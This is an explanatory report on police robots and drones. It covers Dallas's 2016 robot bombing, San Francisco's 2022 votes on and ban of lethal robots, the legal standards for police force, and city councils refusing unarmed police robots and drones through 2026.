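# When democratic publics refuse to let machines use force in policing

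## What does it mean to delegate police force to a machine?

Police officers may lawfully hurt people, and sometimes kill them, to stop a crime or make an arrest. Delegating that power to a machine means having it apply the force, decide whether to apply it, or both. Since 2016, when officers in Dallas, Texas, killed a gunman with a bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives, police in the United States and several other democracies have used or proposed robots and drones that can hurt people. City councils, state legislatures and protesters have stopped some of these proposals, while others have gone ahead. Opponents often call the machines "killer robots", a phrase that covers both a robot that an officer controls remotely and one that picks its own targets.

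### What police robots ordinarily do

Most police robots are not used for force. *Policing Police Robots* (2016), by the law professor Elizabeth Joh, reports that American departments already owned hundreds of robots by 2016, most of them built for bomb disposal. An operator watches through the robot's cameras and handles the suspicious package from a safe distance. The same robots are useful where someone may be armed. *Police can now legally use killer robots* (Har and Lauer, 2022), an Associated Press report, describes officers sending robots into dangerous spaces and using them to talk to barricaded suspects. During the manhunt after the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, police used a robot to lift a tarp and found the suspect underneath. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites a five-month trial in which a tactical unit tested a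 robot with a camera and a siren and concluded that it suited hostage negotiation.

Police also use drones to reach emergencies before officers do. Chula Vista, California, began launching them from the roof of its police headquarters in 2018, and *Regulating Police Robots* (Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, 2023) reports that they have responded to more than 16,000 calls. According to the department's records, drones reached the most serious calls in 3.9 minutes on average, compared with 6.3 for officers on the ground. In nearly a quarter of cases, the operator closed the call without sending anyone. On one call about a man waving a gun, the operator saw that it was a lighter and told the officers who were on their way. Nearby Oceanside added two drones in September 2026, after a pilot program that halved response times for top-priority calls, according to Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion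 of DFR system* (2026) (DFR stands for "drone as first responder").

By comparison, police have rarely used robots to apply force. Isaacs and colleagues mention the Dallas case, Los Angeles County deputies who used a robot to disarm a barricaded hostage-taker, and police abroad who have fitted robots with pepper spray, tear gas and paintballs.

### The act and the decision

When an officer fires a gun, the same person decides that force is warranted and applies it, usually within seconds. A machine can separate these two steps.

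With a remote-controlled machine, a person decides on and triggers every use of force, so the police delegate the act but keep the decision. Some machines also recommend action when their software picks out a person or an event, but a human must approve it before anything happens. A human approval requirement is a rule that a named person must decide before a machine acts against someone. An autonomous machine selects a person and applies force with no human decision in that instance. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) similarly defines autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets by processing sensor data, and the organization expects governments to use them in law enforcement as well as in war.

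A robot's autonomy in movement is separate from its autonomy in using force. Isaacs and colleagues describe robots that a person steers throughout, robots that avoid collisions by themselves, robots that travel to a chosen point while an operator watches, and robots that patrol unsupervised. One robot may switch between several of these modes. China's AnBot, which Joh describes, patrols by itself but uses its electric riot-control tool only on a remote operator's command, so its use of force is remote-controlled.

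The grid below has the degree of delegation on one axis and the severity of the force on the other. A less-lethal weapon, such as a stun gun, pepper spray or rubber bullets, is meant to stop a person without killing them.

| Force | A person controls it remotely | Software recommends, a person approves | The machine acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Chula Vista's drones, flown to emergency calls | A license plate reader that alerts an officer to a wanted car | A driverless patrol car streaming video along a preset route |
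| Less-lethal | A police robot carrying pepper spray | A patrol robot that detects a fight and asks an officer whether to spray (imagined) | An electric fence |
| Lethal | The Dallas robot with its explosive | An armed drone that marks a gunman and waits for an officer's approval (imagined) | A gun wired to fire when a door opens |

Police in Raleigh, North Carolina, were exploring the idea of a driverless patrol car in October 2026, as *Could Driverless Patrol Cars Be Next?* (2026) reported. The pepper spray example comes from Oakland, California, where police gave up a plan to put shotguns on robots after a public backlash but kept the spray, according to Har and Lauer. The imagined patrol robot combines existing parts, since engineers in South Korea have designed patrol robots to detect aggressive behavior. The lower two rows overlap, since Joh notes that at least 48 people died in 2015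 in incidents where American police used Tasers, the best-known brand of stun gun.

The gun wired to a door is the oldest machine in the grid, and judges have considered it for two centuries. In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), decided by the Supreme Court of California, a man whose tools had been stolen rigged a pistol inside his garage to fire when the door opened. The pistol shot a sixteen-year-old in the face. The boy had forced the lock with a crowbar but carried no gun or knife, and the house was empty. The owner argued that because he could lawfully have shot the burglar in person, he could do so with a device. The court upheld his conviction for assault. The judges reasoned that "deadly mechanical devices are without mercy or discretion," whereas someone who is present may realize that deadly force is unnecessary.

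The owner did make a decision when he strung the wire, but it was about whoever might come, and nobody was in a position to revise it when a particular boy turned up. The pistol worked as intended, so the court was not objecting to a malfunction. The same would be true of an autonomous police machine, however much better its sensors, because people would write its rules in advance and be absent when the machine applied them. The public objected to such devices before the judges did. When an English court ruled in 1820 that a trespasser who knew of hidden spring guns could not sue over his injuries, protest led Parliament to make setting them a misdemeanor seven years later, with an exception for guarding a dwelling at night.

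Nearly every police machine that has caused a dispute over force so far has been remote-controlled. Joh stresses that the Dallas robot could not make independent decisions, and the robots that San Francisco's police asked to arm in 2022 were remote-controlled too. The disputes have therefore usually been about delegating the act of force while a person still makes the decision. Objecting to this is still reasonable, because distance can change what that person decides. Isaacs and colleagues worry that operators will use force more readily against a figure on a screen, and that when several officers watch the same feed, each may feel less responsible for what follows. They also give the opposing argument that an operator who is in no danger can wait, and that a group deciding in a quiet room may stay calmer. They call for more study, which seems right because neither effect has been measured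 in policing on any scale.

Joh argues that putting a human "in the loop" may mean little if the approving officer cannot tell how the software reached its recommendation.

### The rules on police force

The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids American police from making unreasonable seizures, and shooting someone counts as seizing them. Courts ask whether the force was "objectively reasonable" from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene. The U.S. Supreme Court's current statement of this test is *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). An officer near Houston had stopped a driver over unpaid tolls, jumped onto the doorsill as the car began to move, and fired two seconds later, killing the driver. The lower courts had considered only those two seconds. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this approach and told judges to weigh the "totality of the circumstances", including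 what led up to the shot. It did not decide whether an officer's own part in creating the danger should count against him.

The test is hard to apply to robots. Courts give officers latitude because officers make quick judgments in fear for their lives, but as Joh points out, neither a remote operator nor a machine has that fear. Isaacs and colleagues note that police may be justified in shooting someone who fires at an officer, but hardly in shooting someone who fires at a robot. They conclude that the standard for robotic force should be far stricter than the one for officers, and that an operator should need a supervisor's approval to fire. But the wider time frame in *Barnes* may suit robots fairly well, because a court reviewing a standoff would have to consider the hours before the robot went in.

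California's rule on deadly force is tighter. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 392* (2019), an officer may use it only if they reasonably believe it is necessary to defend themselves or someone else against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to catch certain fleeing suspects. The suspect must be fleeing after a felony that threatened or caused death or serious injury, and must be likely to cause such harm unless caught at once. A threat is "imminent" only if the person has the present ability, opportunity and apparent intent to carry it out; fear of future harm is not enough, however great. The current *California Penal Code § 835a*, as amended from January 2026, still states that officers should use deadly force "only when necessary in defense of human life".

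California's statute defines deadly force by its risk, not by the weapon, so an explosive on a robot falls under the necessity test. Pepper spray from a robot would ordinarily fall under the looser reasonableness test that the state keeps for lesser force. Officers must also use other available resources where that is safe and feasible. A robot that can open a door or carry a telephone looks like such a resource. This weakens the case for arming it, because the more time the robot can give officers, the harder it is to show that killing was necessary.

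Outside the United States, the common reference is the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), a set of guidelines for governments, not a treaty. Under these principles, officers should try non-violent means first, keep force in proportion to the offense, and use firearms with intent to kill only when "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Governments should develop less-lethal weapons but evaluate and control them carefully. Superiors are responsible for unlawful force they knew or should have known about and did nothing to stop.

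One of the principles bars governments from punishing an officer who, in keeping with the rules, refuses an order to use force. The operator of a remote-controlled machine can still refuse such an order, but with an autonomous machine there is nobody at that point in the chain of command to do so.

### Who can set limits

In the United States, police departments usually make the first decision, and sometimes the only one. Isaacs and colleagues report that New York's police acquired a patrol robot and a four-legged robot with money from seized assets and without a city council vote.

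Councils have more say where a law gives it to them. A California law that took effect shortly before San Francisco's dispute requires police to list their military-grade equipment and seek public approval for its use, which is how armed robots came before San Francisco's elected supervisors. Councils can refuse approval, but they do not always object. Police1's *San Diego approved to deploy new TAC-CAT* (2026) reports that San Diego's council voted unanimously in July 2026 to accept a donated robotic tactical vehicle. In Atlanta, council member Liliana Bakhtiari introduced an ordinance called the H.A.L.T. Act, for Human Authority over Lethal Technology, as WSB-TV's *As AI in policing grows more powerful* (2026) reported in October.

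State legislatures can overrule departments and councils, and a few have banned some armed machines. Campaigners are pressing for more bans, and *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, describes what one should contain. Isaacs and colleagues noted in 2023 that federal aviation rules prohibited weapons on drones. Those rules don't cover ground robots. Joh thinks local control is a poor fit for machines that can use force and wants the federal government to attach conditions to police funding. Isaacs and colleagues expect cities and states to adopt different rules.

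Courts mostly review police force after it has been used, and qualified immunity weakens that review. It protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated a "clearly established" right, which in practice tends to require an earlier case with nearly identical facts. In one case about a police dog, judges held that a ruling protecting a suspect who was lying down did not clearly establish the rights of a man sitting with his arms raised. Every new feature of a robot would give the defense another difference of this kind to cite.

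Manufacturers can refuse to build or sell armed robots. Boston Dynamics, which makes the four-legged robot Spot, and five other companies pledged not to weaponize their robots and to review what customers intended to do with them. The pledge binds only the companies that signed it, and another firm, Ghost Robotics, has demonstrated a robot with a firearm mounted on it.

### Legitimacy as belief and as desert

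Arguments about who should decide soon turn into arguments about legitimacy, which has two meanings. Social scientists mostly use the word for people's belief that an authority has the right to act and that they should obey it. Lawyers and philosophers often mean that the authority deserves this belief, whether or not anyone holds it. Surveys can measure the belief, but judging whether an authority deserves it requires arguments about such things as votes, rights and accountability.

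Isaacs and colleagues use both senses. In asking whether robots should ever stop people in the street, they worry that a robot's appearance or manner of speaking could undermine trust, which is part of the belief. In discussing police who buy robots without asking, they hold that police activity is legitimate only if elected representatives have authorized it, which is a claim about desert. A robot bought without that authorization fails their requirement even if residents like it.

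Either the belief or the authorization can exist without the other. Dallas police improvised their use of the robot in an emergency, and the chief won wide praise for his handling of the standoff. San Francisco's supervisors voted eight to three to give their police a standing authorization, meaning a written policy that permits a kind of force in advance, but revoked it after a public backlash.

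## What happened when Dallas police killed with a robot and San Francisco police asked to?

### Dallas, July 2016

On the evening of July 7, 2016, hundreds of people marched through downtown Dallas to protest the police killings of two Black men, Alton Sterling in Louisiana and Philando Castile in Minnesota. As the march was ending, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army Reserve veteran, began shooting at the officers guarding it. He killed five officers and wounded nine others and two civilians. Officers cornered him in a second-floor hallway at El Centro College, where he traded fire with them and talked to a negotiator for about two hours. He said he wanted to kill white officers and had planted bombs.

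The police chief, David Brown, thought rushing Johnson or moving a sniper into position would expose more officers to Johnson's rifle, so he asked the tactical team for another option. The team attached about a pound of plastic explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove it up to a wall near Johnson and detonated the explosive in the early hours of July 8, killing him. According to Mission Local (2022), a San Francisco news site, this was the first time police in the United States had killed a suspect with a robot.

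Prosecutors took the killing to a Dallas County grand jury, which declined in January 2018 to charge any officer. A grand jury decides only whether the evidence justifies a criminal case, and it gives no reasons, so its decision did not settle whether Johnson was still an imminent threat once officers had him cornered. Brown had good grounds to think so, since Johnson was armed, had kept shooting and would not surrender. But Johnson was confined to one stretch of hallway, and the robot that delivered the explosives could probably have delivered tear gas instead.

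Few people objected publicly. Some lawyers and civil liberties advocates worried about the precedent, as Joh did in her paper that year, but there was no campaign against the police in Dallas like the one in San Francisco six years later. Brown said he would make the same decision again.

### California's equipment law

In California, the question arose from a state law rather than an emergency. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 481 (AB 481) on September 30, 2021. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 257-22* (2022) describes the law's requirements. The law covers a long list of equipment, including remotely piloted robots and drones, armored vehicles, explosive breaching tools and launchers for rubber bullets. Police need their elected governing body's approval before they seek money for such equipment, buy or borrow it, or use what they already own in a way the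 body has not approved.

To get that approval, a department must submit a written policy describing each type of equipment, its cost, its permitted uses, the training required and how residents can complain. The elected body may approve the policy only if it finds, among other things, that police have no reasonable alternative that would keep officers and civilians as safe. Every year the department must publish a report on how it used the equipment and hold a public meeting. The elected body then decides whether to renew its approval.

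The issue came up first in Oakland, where police discussed the PAN disruptor with their civilian oversight council. This robot attachment uses a blank shotgun shell to blast pressurized water into a suspected bomb. The police acknowledged that in an emergency they could load it with live rounds, which would make it a remote-controlled shotgun. Mission Local reports that in October 2022 the department removed the language that would have let it kill with robots, but said it hoped to pursue the option later.

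San Francisco's police had two PAN disruptors and 17 robots, 12 of which worked. One of the robots was the same model Dallas had used. The police had never attacked anyone with a robot, and the first policy they submitted did not mention lethal force. Supervisor Aaron Peskin, who chaired the committee reviewing it, added a sentence forbidding police to use robots "as a Use of Force against any person".

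The police crossed it out and wrote instead that robots "will only be used as a deadly force option" when the risk of death to officers or the public was imminent and would "outweigh any other force option available to SFPD". Read literally, this wording did not require officers to try anything else first. Peskin still accepted it because the police had persuaded him that lethal force might be the only option in some scenarios. His committee approved the draft unanimously.

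### The case for the policy

Axios' *New ordinance lets police robots use lethal force* (2022) reports that at the full board's meeting on November 29, 2022, Assistant Chief David Lazar gave the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas as an example of when police might need a lethal robot. After the vote, Chief William Scott also cited mass violence, which he said was becoming more common, and called such robots "a last resort option" in the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022). The department wanted to be able to send in a robot with an explosive charge to breach a building and incapacitate or disorient an armed person inside. It had no plans to put guns on robots.

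Las Vegas is a weak example for the police argument. The gunman there fired from a hotel's thirty-second floor for about ten minutes, and he had killed himself by the time officers blew open his door about an hour later. A robot could hardly have reached him while he was shooting. The argument better fits a siege like the one in Dallas, where the gunman is trapped but still dangerous and somebody has to go in. Supporters of the policy stressed that a robot can spare an officer's life in that situation. After the board reversed itself, the headline of a California Globe article by Symon (2022) included a critic's charge that the supervisors did not care whether officers' lives were at risk.

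Supporters also thought opponents had exaggerated. SF Independent Journal describes a visibly annoyed Supervisor Rafael Mandelman accusing civil liberties groups of sensationalizing "killer robots". Mayor London Breed, whose office sponsored the ordinance, said in an interview that the robots were "not trained to shoot people" and that misinformation was spreading. Both had a point, since an officer would have decided each time whether to use force. Peskin defended the policy as a provision for a "virtually unimaginable emergency", according to ABC 17 News.

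A San Francisco police spokesman told Mission Local that the department had no specific plan for using lethal force by robot because it would happen so rarely. AB 481 lets supervisors approve equipment only if no alternative would do, which is hard to judge without a plan for how police would use it.

### The case against it

Opponents objected first to militarization. Tifanei Moyer, of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights of the San Francisco Bay Area, told Mission Local that the city was debating whether police could "use robots to execute citizens without a trial, jury, or judge". Jennifer Tu of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization that tracks police equipment, argued that hurting someone through a video screen is very different from hurting someone in front of you. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had warned that operators see less than officers at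 the scene, and so are more likely to use force wrongly or on the wrong person. The Rutherford Institute, a Virginia civil liberties organization, also raised concerns about excessive force by militarized police in a letter to the board, *San Francisco Police Department’s Proposed Use of Equipment Policy* (2022).

Critics also feared that police would use the power more widely over time. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) pointed to a history of "misuse and mission creep" with police equipment. The draft gave some reason for this worry because it allowed police to use robots for serving warrants and arresting suspects as well as for critical incidents. The same machines would therefore be present at many events far less extreme than a mass shooting.

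Race was a large part of the argument. Supervisor Dean Preston said that San Francisco's police were 12 times more likely to use force against Black residents than against white ones, and that any new tool would fall disproportionately on Black and brown people. KQED reported that he also told the board he was shocked to be having the debate only two years after the country had recognized how police used deadly force against Black and brown people. The ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco’s Killer Robot Debate* reports that Black people were 9.7 times and Latino people 4.3 times more likely to be killed between 2013 and 2021. These ratios explain why some residents had little trust in whoever would give the order, but they do not measure how much of the gap comes from officers' bias, and a robot used once in a decade would barely change them.

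A local group called Wealth and Disparities in the Black Community complained that it had heard of the vote only days beforehand, despite having worked on police violence for six years. The San Francisco Police Commission's *Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy* (2023) reports 11 public hearings between May and December 2022, which the police could cite as evidence of a long public process. But the sentence on deadly force was added only during the committee's review, so someone who had read the original draft in May would not have seen it.

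### The votes

San Francisco's supervisors must approve an ordinance at two separate meetings. The second vote is usually a formality, but this time the week between votes gave opponents time to organize. On Monday, December 5, three supervisors joined protesters outside City Hall. The Associated Press reported dozens of people, while Preston's office put the crowd at over 100 in *Following Local and International Outcry, San Francisco Reverses Course*. Some carried signs reading "We all saw that movie… No Killer Robots."

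The next day the board reversed itself, and accounts of the margin differ. *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022), an Associated Press story in Fortune, describes a unanimous vote to ban lethal robots, whereas the ACLU of Northern California gives the vote as 8–3. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2022) for November 29 and its minutes for December 6 show that the ban passed 8–3 and that the whole equipment ordinance, including the ban, then passed 11–0.

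| Date in 2022 | What the supervisors voted on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 29 | Supervisor Hillary Ronen's amendment to the policy | Failed, 5–6 |
| November 29 | Requiring officers to try or rule out alternatives before using a robot to kill | Passed, 9–2 |
| November 29 | Letting only three senior commanders authorize it | Passed, 11–0 |
| November 29 | The ordinance, with lethal robots allowed | Passed, 8–3 |
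| December 6 | Deleting the previous week's changes and adding nothing | Passed, 6–5, then rescinded, 11–0 |
| December 6 | Deleting those changes and adding the ban | Passed, 8–3 |
| December 6 | The ordinance, with the ban | Passed, 11–0 |
| December 6 | Sending a copy of the robot section back to committee | Passed, 11–0 |
| December 13 | The ordinance, with the ban, on its final vote | Passed, 10–1 |

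The wording the board approved on November 29 was stricter than the police draft. Under Peskin's amendment, police could use a robot to kill only if officers "cannot subdue the threat after using alternative force options" or trying to de-escalate, or if they had evaluated those methods and concluded that neither would work. Only the chief, the assistant chief of operations or the deputy chief of special operations could give the order.

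The odd 6–5 vote on December 6 seems to have resulted from a drafting mistake. The motion deleted Peskin's changes to the police draft without replacing them. Read literally, it would have removed the safeguards and left the police department's looser sentence in place. This may be why Ronen and board president Shamann Walton, both firm opponents of armed robots, voted against it. The supervisors unanimously rescinded the vote and then adopted a one-sentence ban: "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option."

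Mandelman, Catherine Stefani and Matt Dorsey, a former police spokesman, voted against the ban but for the ordinance that contained it. They presumably supported the ordinance because the department needed an approved policy to keep using the rest of its equipment. A week later, Dorsey cast the only vote against final passage.

Five supervisors had changed sides: Peskin, Gordon Mar, Connie Chan, Myrna Melgar and Ahsha Safai. Mar was the first, announcing his decision the day before the vote. He had lost his seat in the November election, so he no longer had to please voters. According to Mission Local, he had grown uncomfortable with the precedent for cities less committed to police accountability, and he did not think it a step forward to make state violence "more remote, distanced, & less human". Chan wanted time for experts to weigh in, according to KQED's *In Reversal, SF Temporarily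 Bans Police From Using Robots to Kill*. Peskin said that police should keep their robots for scouting and bomb removal while the city continued a "very controversial discussion". Of the three, only Mar objected to the idea itself rather than giving a reason for delay.

Mandelman's side complained that nothing of substance had changed in a week. That is largely right, because the police had offered no new plan and opponents had no new evidence, but attention had grown and by then was national. Three of the five, Mar, Chan and Melgar, had also been lukewarm from the start. They had voted for Ronen's failed amendment on November 29 before voting for the ordinance.

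### The rule since then

The mayor signed the ordinance on December 22, 2022, and it took effect a month later. The board also sent a copy to its Rules Committee so that members could reconsider lethal robots, but that copy seems never to have left the committee.

The ban faced a possible threat in March 2024, when San Francisco's voters passed Proposition E, a measure backed by Breed that lets police adopt some new technology without the supervisors' prior approval. 48 Hills' *SF cops haven't disclosed the latest in military gear* (2024) asked whether police could use the measure to bring lethal robots back and report on them afterwards. The police did not try, and in its *Response to AB 481 Letter of Inquiry* (2024) the San Francisco Police Department accepted that new categories of equipment still needed the board's approval. It also said that if it bought a four-legged robot, it would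 not use it as a deadly force option.

The ban was still in force in 2026, and the sentence remains in the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy*. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Resolution No. 390-26* (2026) records an 11–0 vote on June 30, 2026, to let police keep using the equipment. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists seven operations in which officers threw small camera robots into buildings to find suspects. There were no injuries or complaints.

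The ban covers only deadly force, whereas the sentence Peskin first proposed would have barred robots from using any force against anyone. The police still have two PAN disruptors for their robots, and the policy permits breaching tools of this kind to open doors and devices in encounters with barricaded suspects and active shooters. In 2022 the department classed an explosive charge delivered by robot as intermediate force unless it killed or seriously injured someone, so a commander might claim that a charge meant only to disorient was allowed. That would be a poor argument under California's risk-based definition of deadly force.

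### An emergency decision and a standing authorization

Brown decided to use a robot to kill one man, who was still armed and whose crimes everyone knew. San Francisco's supervisors had to decide whether to allow robot killings of people nobody could yet name, in situations the police could not describe, on the judgment of whoever might later hold three posts. Someone could reasonably accept Brown's decision and still oppose a standing authorization. Such an authorization also gives a department a reason to train and buy equipment for robot killings, which makes them more likely.

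San Francisco's amended policy named the people who could authorize police to kill with a robot and required them to consider alternatives, and elected officials would have reviewed it every year. Dallas had no such rule, and the public could judge what the police had done only afterward. If police are going to kill with robots anyway, a policy like San Francisco's is probably better than none. Opponents rejected that premise and thought permission would lead to killings that otherwise would not happen, and neither city's record is enough to tell who was right.

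A standing authorization is also easier to oppose than a one-time decision. San Francisco's opponents had a text to quote, a date for the second vote, and eight named supervisors to lobby. In Dallas, nobody outside the police knew of the plan until Johnson was dead. So the quiet in Dallas and the outcry in San Francisco do not prove that people object more to a standing authorization than to a single use. Some Dallas residents might have protested if they had been asked in advance.

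The comparison has other problems. Dallas was mourning five officers, while San Francisco voted two years after George Floyd's murder set off nationwide protests against the police. The cities' politics also differ. San Francisco's proposal might have alarmed people as what psychologists call a dread risk, a hazard that feels deadly and beyond one's control, but the robot bomb in Dallas might have done the same.

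In California, AB 481 also limits improvisation, because police need approval before they use listed equipment in a new way. On a plain reading, a chief who copied Brown would need a vote first, and there would be no time to hold one. In practice, much depends on each local policy. Tu told Mission Local that most departments, as far as she knew, had not mentioned robots at all, which left only general restrictions on force. The governor later vetoed a bill for a statewide ban. San Francisco's commanders have less room than those departments. In a siege like the one in Dallas, they would have to find another way or break the city's rule. If they broke it and killed someone, prosecutors would judge the killing by the state's necessity test.

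## Why have cities refused police robots and drones that carry no weapon?

The alarm in San Francisco is easy to understand, because its supervisors were deciding whether police could kill with a robot. But cities have also refused police machines that carry no weapon, including drones that film the scene of a 911 call and a four-legged robot with cameras. Some of the opponents' objections were more about the police or the manufacturer than the machine.

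| City | Date | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | April 2021 | Lease of a four-legged robot | Police ended the lease early |
| New York | April 2023 | Purchase of two such robots | Went ahead |
| Los Angeles | May 2023 | Gift of a four-legged robot | Council accepted it, 8–4 |
| Minneapolis | July 2026 | Free 75-day trial of drones sent to 911 calls | Failed in the council, 6–6 |
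| St. Paul | September 2026 | $200,000 federal grant to expand a drone program | Council withdrew it |

### Robot dogs in New York and Los Angeles

New York's police leased Spot, a Boston Dynamics robot, and called it Digidog. It can climb stairs and carry cameras into a room before officers enter. In February 2021 officers took it to a home invasion in the Bronx, and video of the robot spread online. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, whose district included part of the Bronx, objected that police were testing surveillance robots on low-income communities of color. In April a second video showed the robot at a public housing building in Manhattan.

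City council leaders subpoenaed records about the robot, and the police disclosed that they had ended their contract for it, worth about $94,000, months early. The department's intelligence chief complained that people had made the robot a target in arguments about race and surveillance. A spokesman for Mayor Bill de Blasio called the robot "creepy" and was glad it was gone.

*Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) collects complaints about police robots from several American cities. Residents were angry about the expense and about having no part in the robots' development. One critic called a police robot "another danger for Black & Latino residents". Police did not always answer when people asked what the robots were for.

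Two years later, under a new mayor, New York's police got the robot back, hardly changed. Eric Adams, a former police captain who had campaigned on reducing crime, announced in April 2023 that the department would buy two with $750,000 in seized assets and use them in emergencies such as hostage standoffs. He blamed a few loud critics for the earlier withdrawal.

In Los Angeles, a private foundation that raises money for the police offered them a Spot robot worth about $278,000. California's equipment law required the city council to approve the gift. The council put off a decision in March 2023 and accepted the robot in May. Opponents feared that police would use it to watch Black and Latino neighborhoods and might one day arm it. The department promised that the robot would carry no weapon or facial recognition software, and that only the tactical unit would use it. The council also required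 reports every three months. These limits addressed the critics' fears more directly than anything New York's police had offered in 2021, although the eight council members who voted yes might have done so without them.

### Drones in Minneapolis and St. Paul

The Minneapolis proposal came from LaTrisha Vetaw, who represents Ward 4 on the city's north side. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council rejects police drone contract with controversial Skydio* (2026) reports that the manufacturer, Skydio, would have lent the city drones for 75 days for free. The drones would have flown from a fire station to 911 calls and streamed video to dispatchers, who could decide whether to send officers. Supporters hoped this would help a short-staffed police department.

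Police in north Minneapolis take 7 minutes 48 seconds on average to respond (Gupta, 2026, *Minneapolis City Council rejects Skydio drone contract, citing past ICE sales*). Skydio calculated that its drones could have reached 4,643 of the precinct's 33,402 most urgent calls in 2025 within two minutes. The company put this at over 17 percent, but Stern (2026, *40 Speak Out, Zero in Favor*) corrected the figure to 13.9 percent.

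At a committee hearing on July 8, 40 residents spoke against the trial and nobody spoke for it. The committee sent it to the full council without a recommendation. Residents also submitted 165 pages of written comments, most of them hostile. On July 16 the council split six to six with one member absent, and the proposal failed.

In neighboring St. Paul, police had used Skydio drones since 2023 and by 2026 were launching them from three fixed docks. In about six weeks that summer, the drones flew almost 600 missions. Police credited them with helping find at least 45 people and contributing to 46 arrests, though these figures don't show how many of those people officers would have found anyway. The department then asked the council to accept a Justice Department grant that would expand the program through the end of 2028, Combs (2026) reported in *Overview* before the vote.

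On September 2, the St. Paul City Council postponed its decision on a grant request to expand the police drone program. *St. Paul City Council blocks expansion of police drone program* (Pofahl, 2026) reports that days before the council's second meeting, police used a drone to find and rescue a child struggling in a pond. They released video of the rescue the day before the meeting. One resident called it a disgrace that police were lobbying for the program on social media. On September 9, the council withdrew the grant resolution. Members would not support an expansion until police had addressed their questions, according to MPR News' *St. Paul City Council pulls grant request for police drone expansion* (2026). The police could still use their existing drones.

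### What opponents objected to

Surveillance came up in every city. In Minneapolis, Vetaw said the drones could not be used for it because someone would have to call 911 before one took off. Andy Skoogman, a city safety official, added that state law bars police drones from random surveillance and from carrying weapons or facial recognition. Critics replied that the law has exceptions. One allows police to fly drones without a warrant over public events where attendees face a heightened risk (Ibrahim, 2026, *Minneapolis police drone debate draws packed crowds concerned about privacy*). Several residents expected police to use that exception to watch protests. The trial did not cover large events, but North News' *Controversial drone pilot program dies after deadlocked city council vote* reports that city traffic staff had already suggested using drones to watch intersections during such events.

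Opponents also worried about what would happen to the video. Canizares (2026), in *Minneapolis Drone Contract Fails in 6-6 Council Vote*, names the lack of reliable privacy safeguards as one of the two sticking points for members who voted no. Police planned to delete most footage within a week and keep evidence indefinitely. Three days before the vote, Wired reported that Skydio had left hours of San Francisco police footage open to anyone on the internet. In one clip, a drone answering a report of a prowler zoomed in on a young person wearing headphones on a rooftop, then flew away. Vetaw's safeguard would not have prevented this, because someone had called the police.

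The other objection was to Skydio's customers, who include U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Israeli military. The previous winter, two residents, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, had died during Operation Metro Surge, a large ICE enforcement operation in the Minneapolis area. Some opponents did not want the city to do business with a company that had such customers, however Minneapolis used the drones. Others feared that ICE would obtain Skydio's data, and Council Member Soren Stevenson thought it "naive" to believe otherwise. Selling drones to ICE does not by itself give the agency access to another customer's video, but the leak in San Francisco had just weakened the company's assurances.

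Vetaw answered that the city could never consistently refuse every company that deals with a federal agency whose policies it opposes. Mayor Jacob Frey, who also supported the trial, said that rejecting it would send no message to Israel and would make residents "collateral damage because of geopolitics".

Outsiders or seized assets paid for most of these machines, which weakened the objection about cost. The Minneapolis trial was free, the Los Angeles robot was a gift, and St. Paul would have used federal money. Critics were arguing instead about priorities and what would follow. Minneapolis police had overspent their 2025 budget by $21 million, and residents at the hearing wanted the city to spend on other things. Opponents on the council predicted that a free trial would never end. That is a fair worry about any such sales offer, though a paid contract would have needed another vote.

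Resemblance to weapons mattered most for the robot dogs, which people compared to killer robots in films and television. They had some reason to imagine an armed version, because in February 2021 an art collective called MSCHF mounted a paintball gun on a Spot and let strangers fire it over the internet. Boston Dynamics condemned the stunt. In Minneapolis, opponents associated Skydio's drones with weapons because the company sold to the military. Meredith Aby, a resident, told the committee that opponents saw the drones as "weapons of war and mass surveillance". That objection would apply even if state law barred guns on the city's own drones.

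These objections all reflected past abuse by the police. A Minneapolis officer murdered George Floyd in 2020, and the U.S. Justice Department concluded in 2023 that the city's police used excessive force and discriminated against Black and Native American people. Maamoun Slayhi of the Free Palestine Coalition said that the precinct chosen for the trial was known for discrimination and that the drones would make "every person" there a suspect. *‘Eyes in the sky’* (2026), an article in the trade publication sUAS News, reports that many written comments described federal drones flying low over neighborhoods at night during Operation Metro Surge.

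### Are people judging the police or the machine?

Public opposition seems to depend more on who uses the machines, and where, than on the machines themselves. New York's fire department bought two Spots in 2022 and sent one into a collapsed parking garage in April 2023, and hardly anyone protested. Skydio has 236 police partners nationwide, five of them in Minnesota. In July 2025, the Minnetonka Police Department (2025) announced the state's first program for sending drones to 911 calls, and the program was still running a year later. Minnetonka, a Minneapolis suburb, is richer and whiter than north Minneapolis, and its police had no record comparable to that of the Minneapolis police.

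This comparison makes distrust of the police look like the better explanation, but it is imperfect. Firefighters do not arrest people, so a robot that films for them threatens residents less. Minnetonka also started before Operation Metro Surge and before Skydio's sales became a local political issue. Police programs elsewhere have also failed for other reasons. The city council in Bridgeport, Connecticut, rejected two self-flying drones after residents objected on privacy grounds, according to Connecticut Public's *Bridgeport police drone plan not cleared for take off, for now* (2026).

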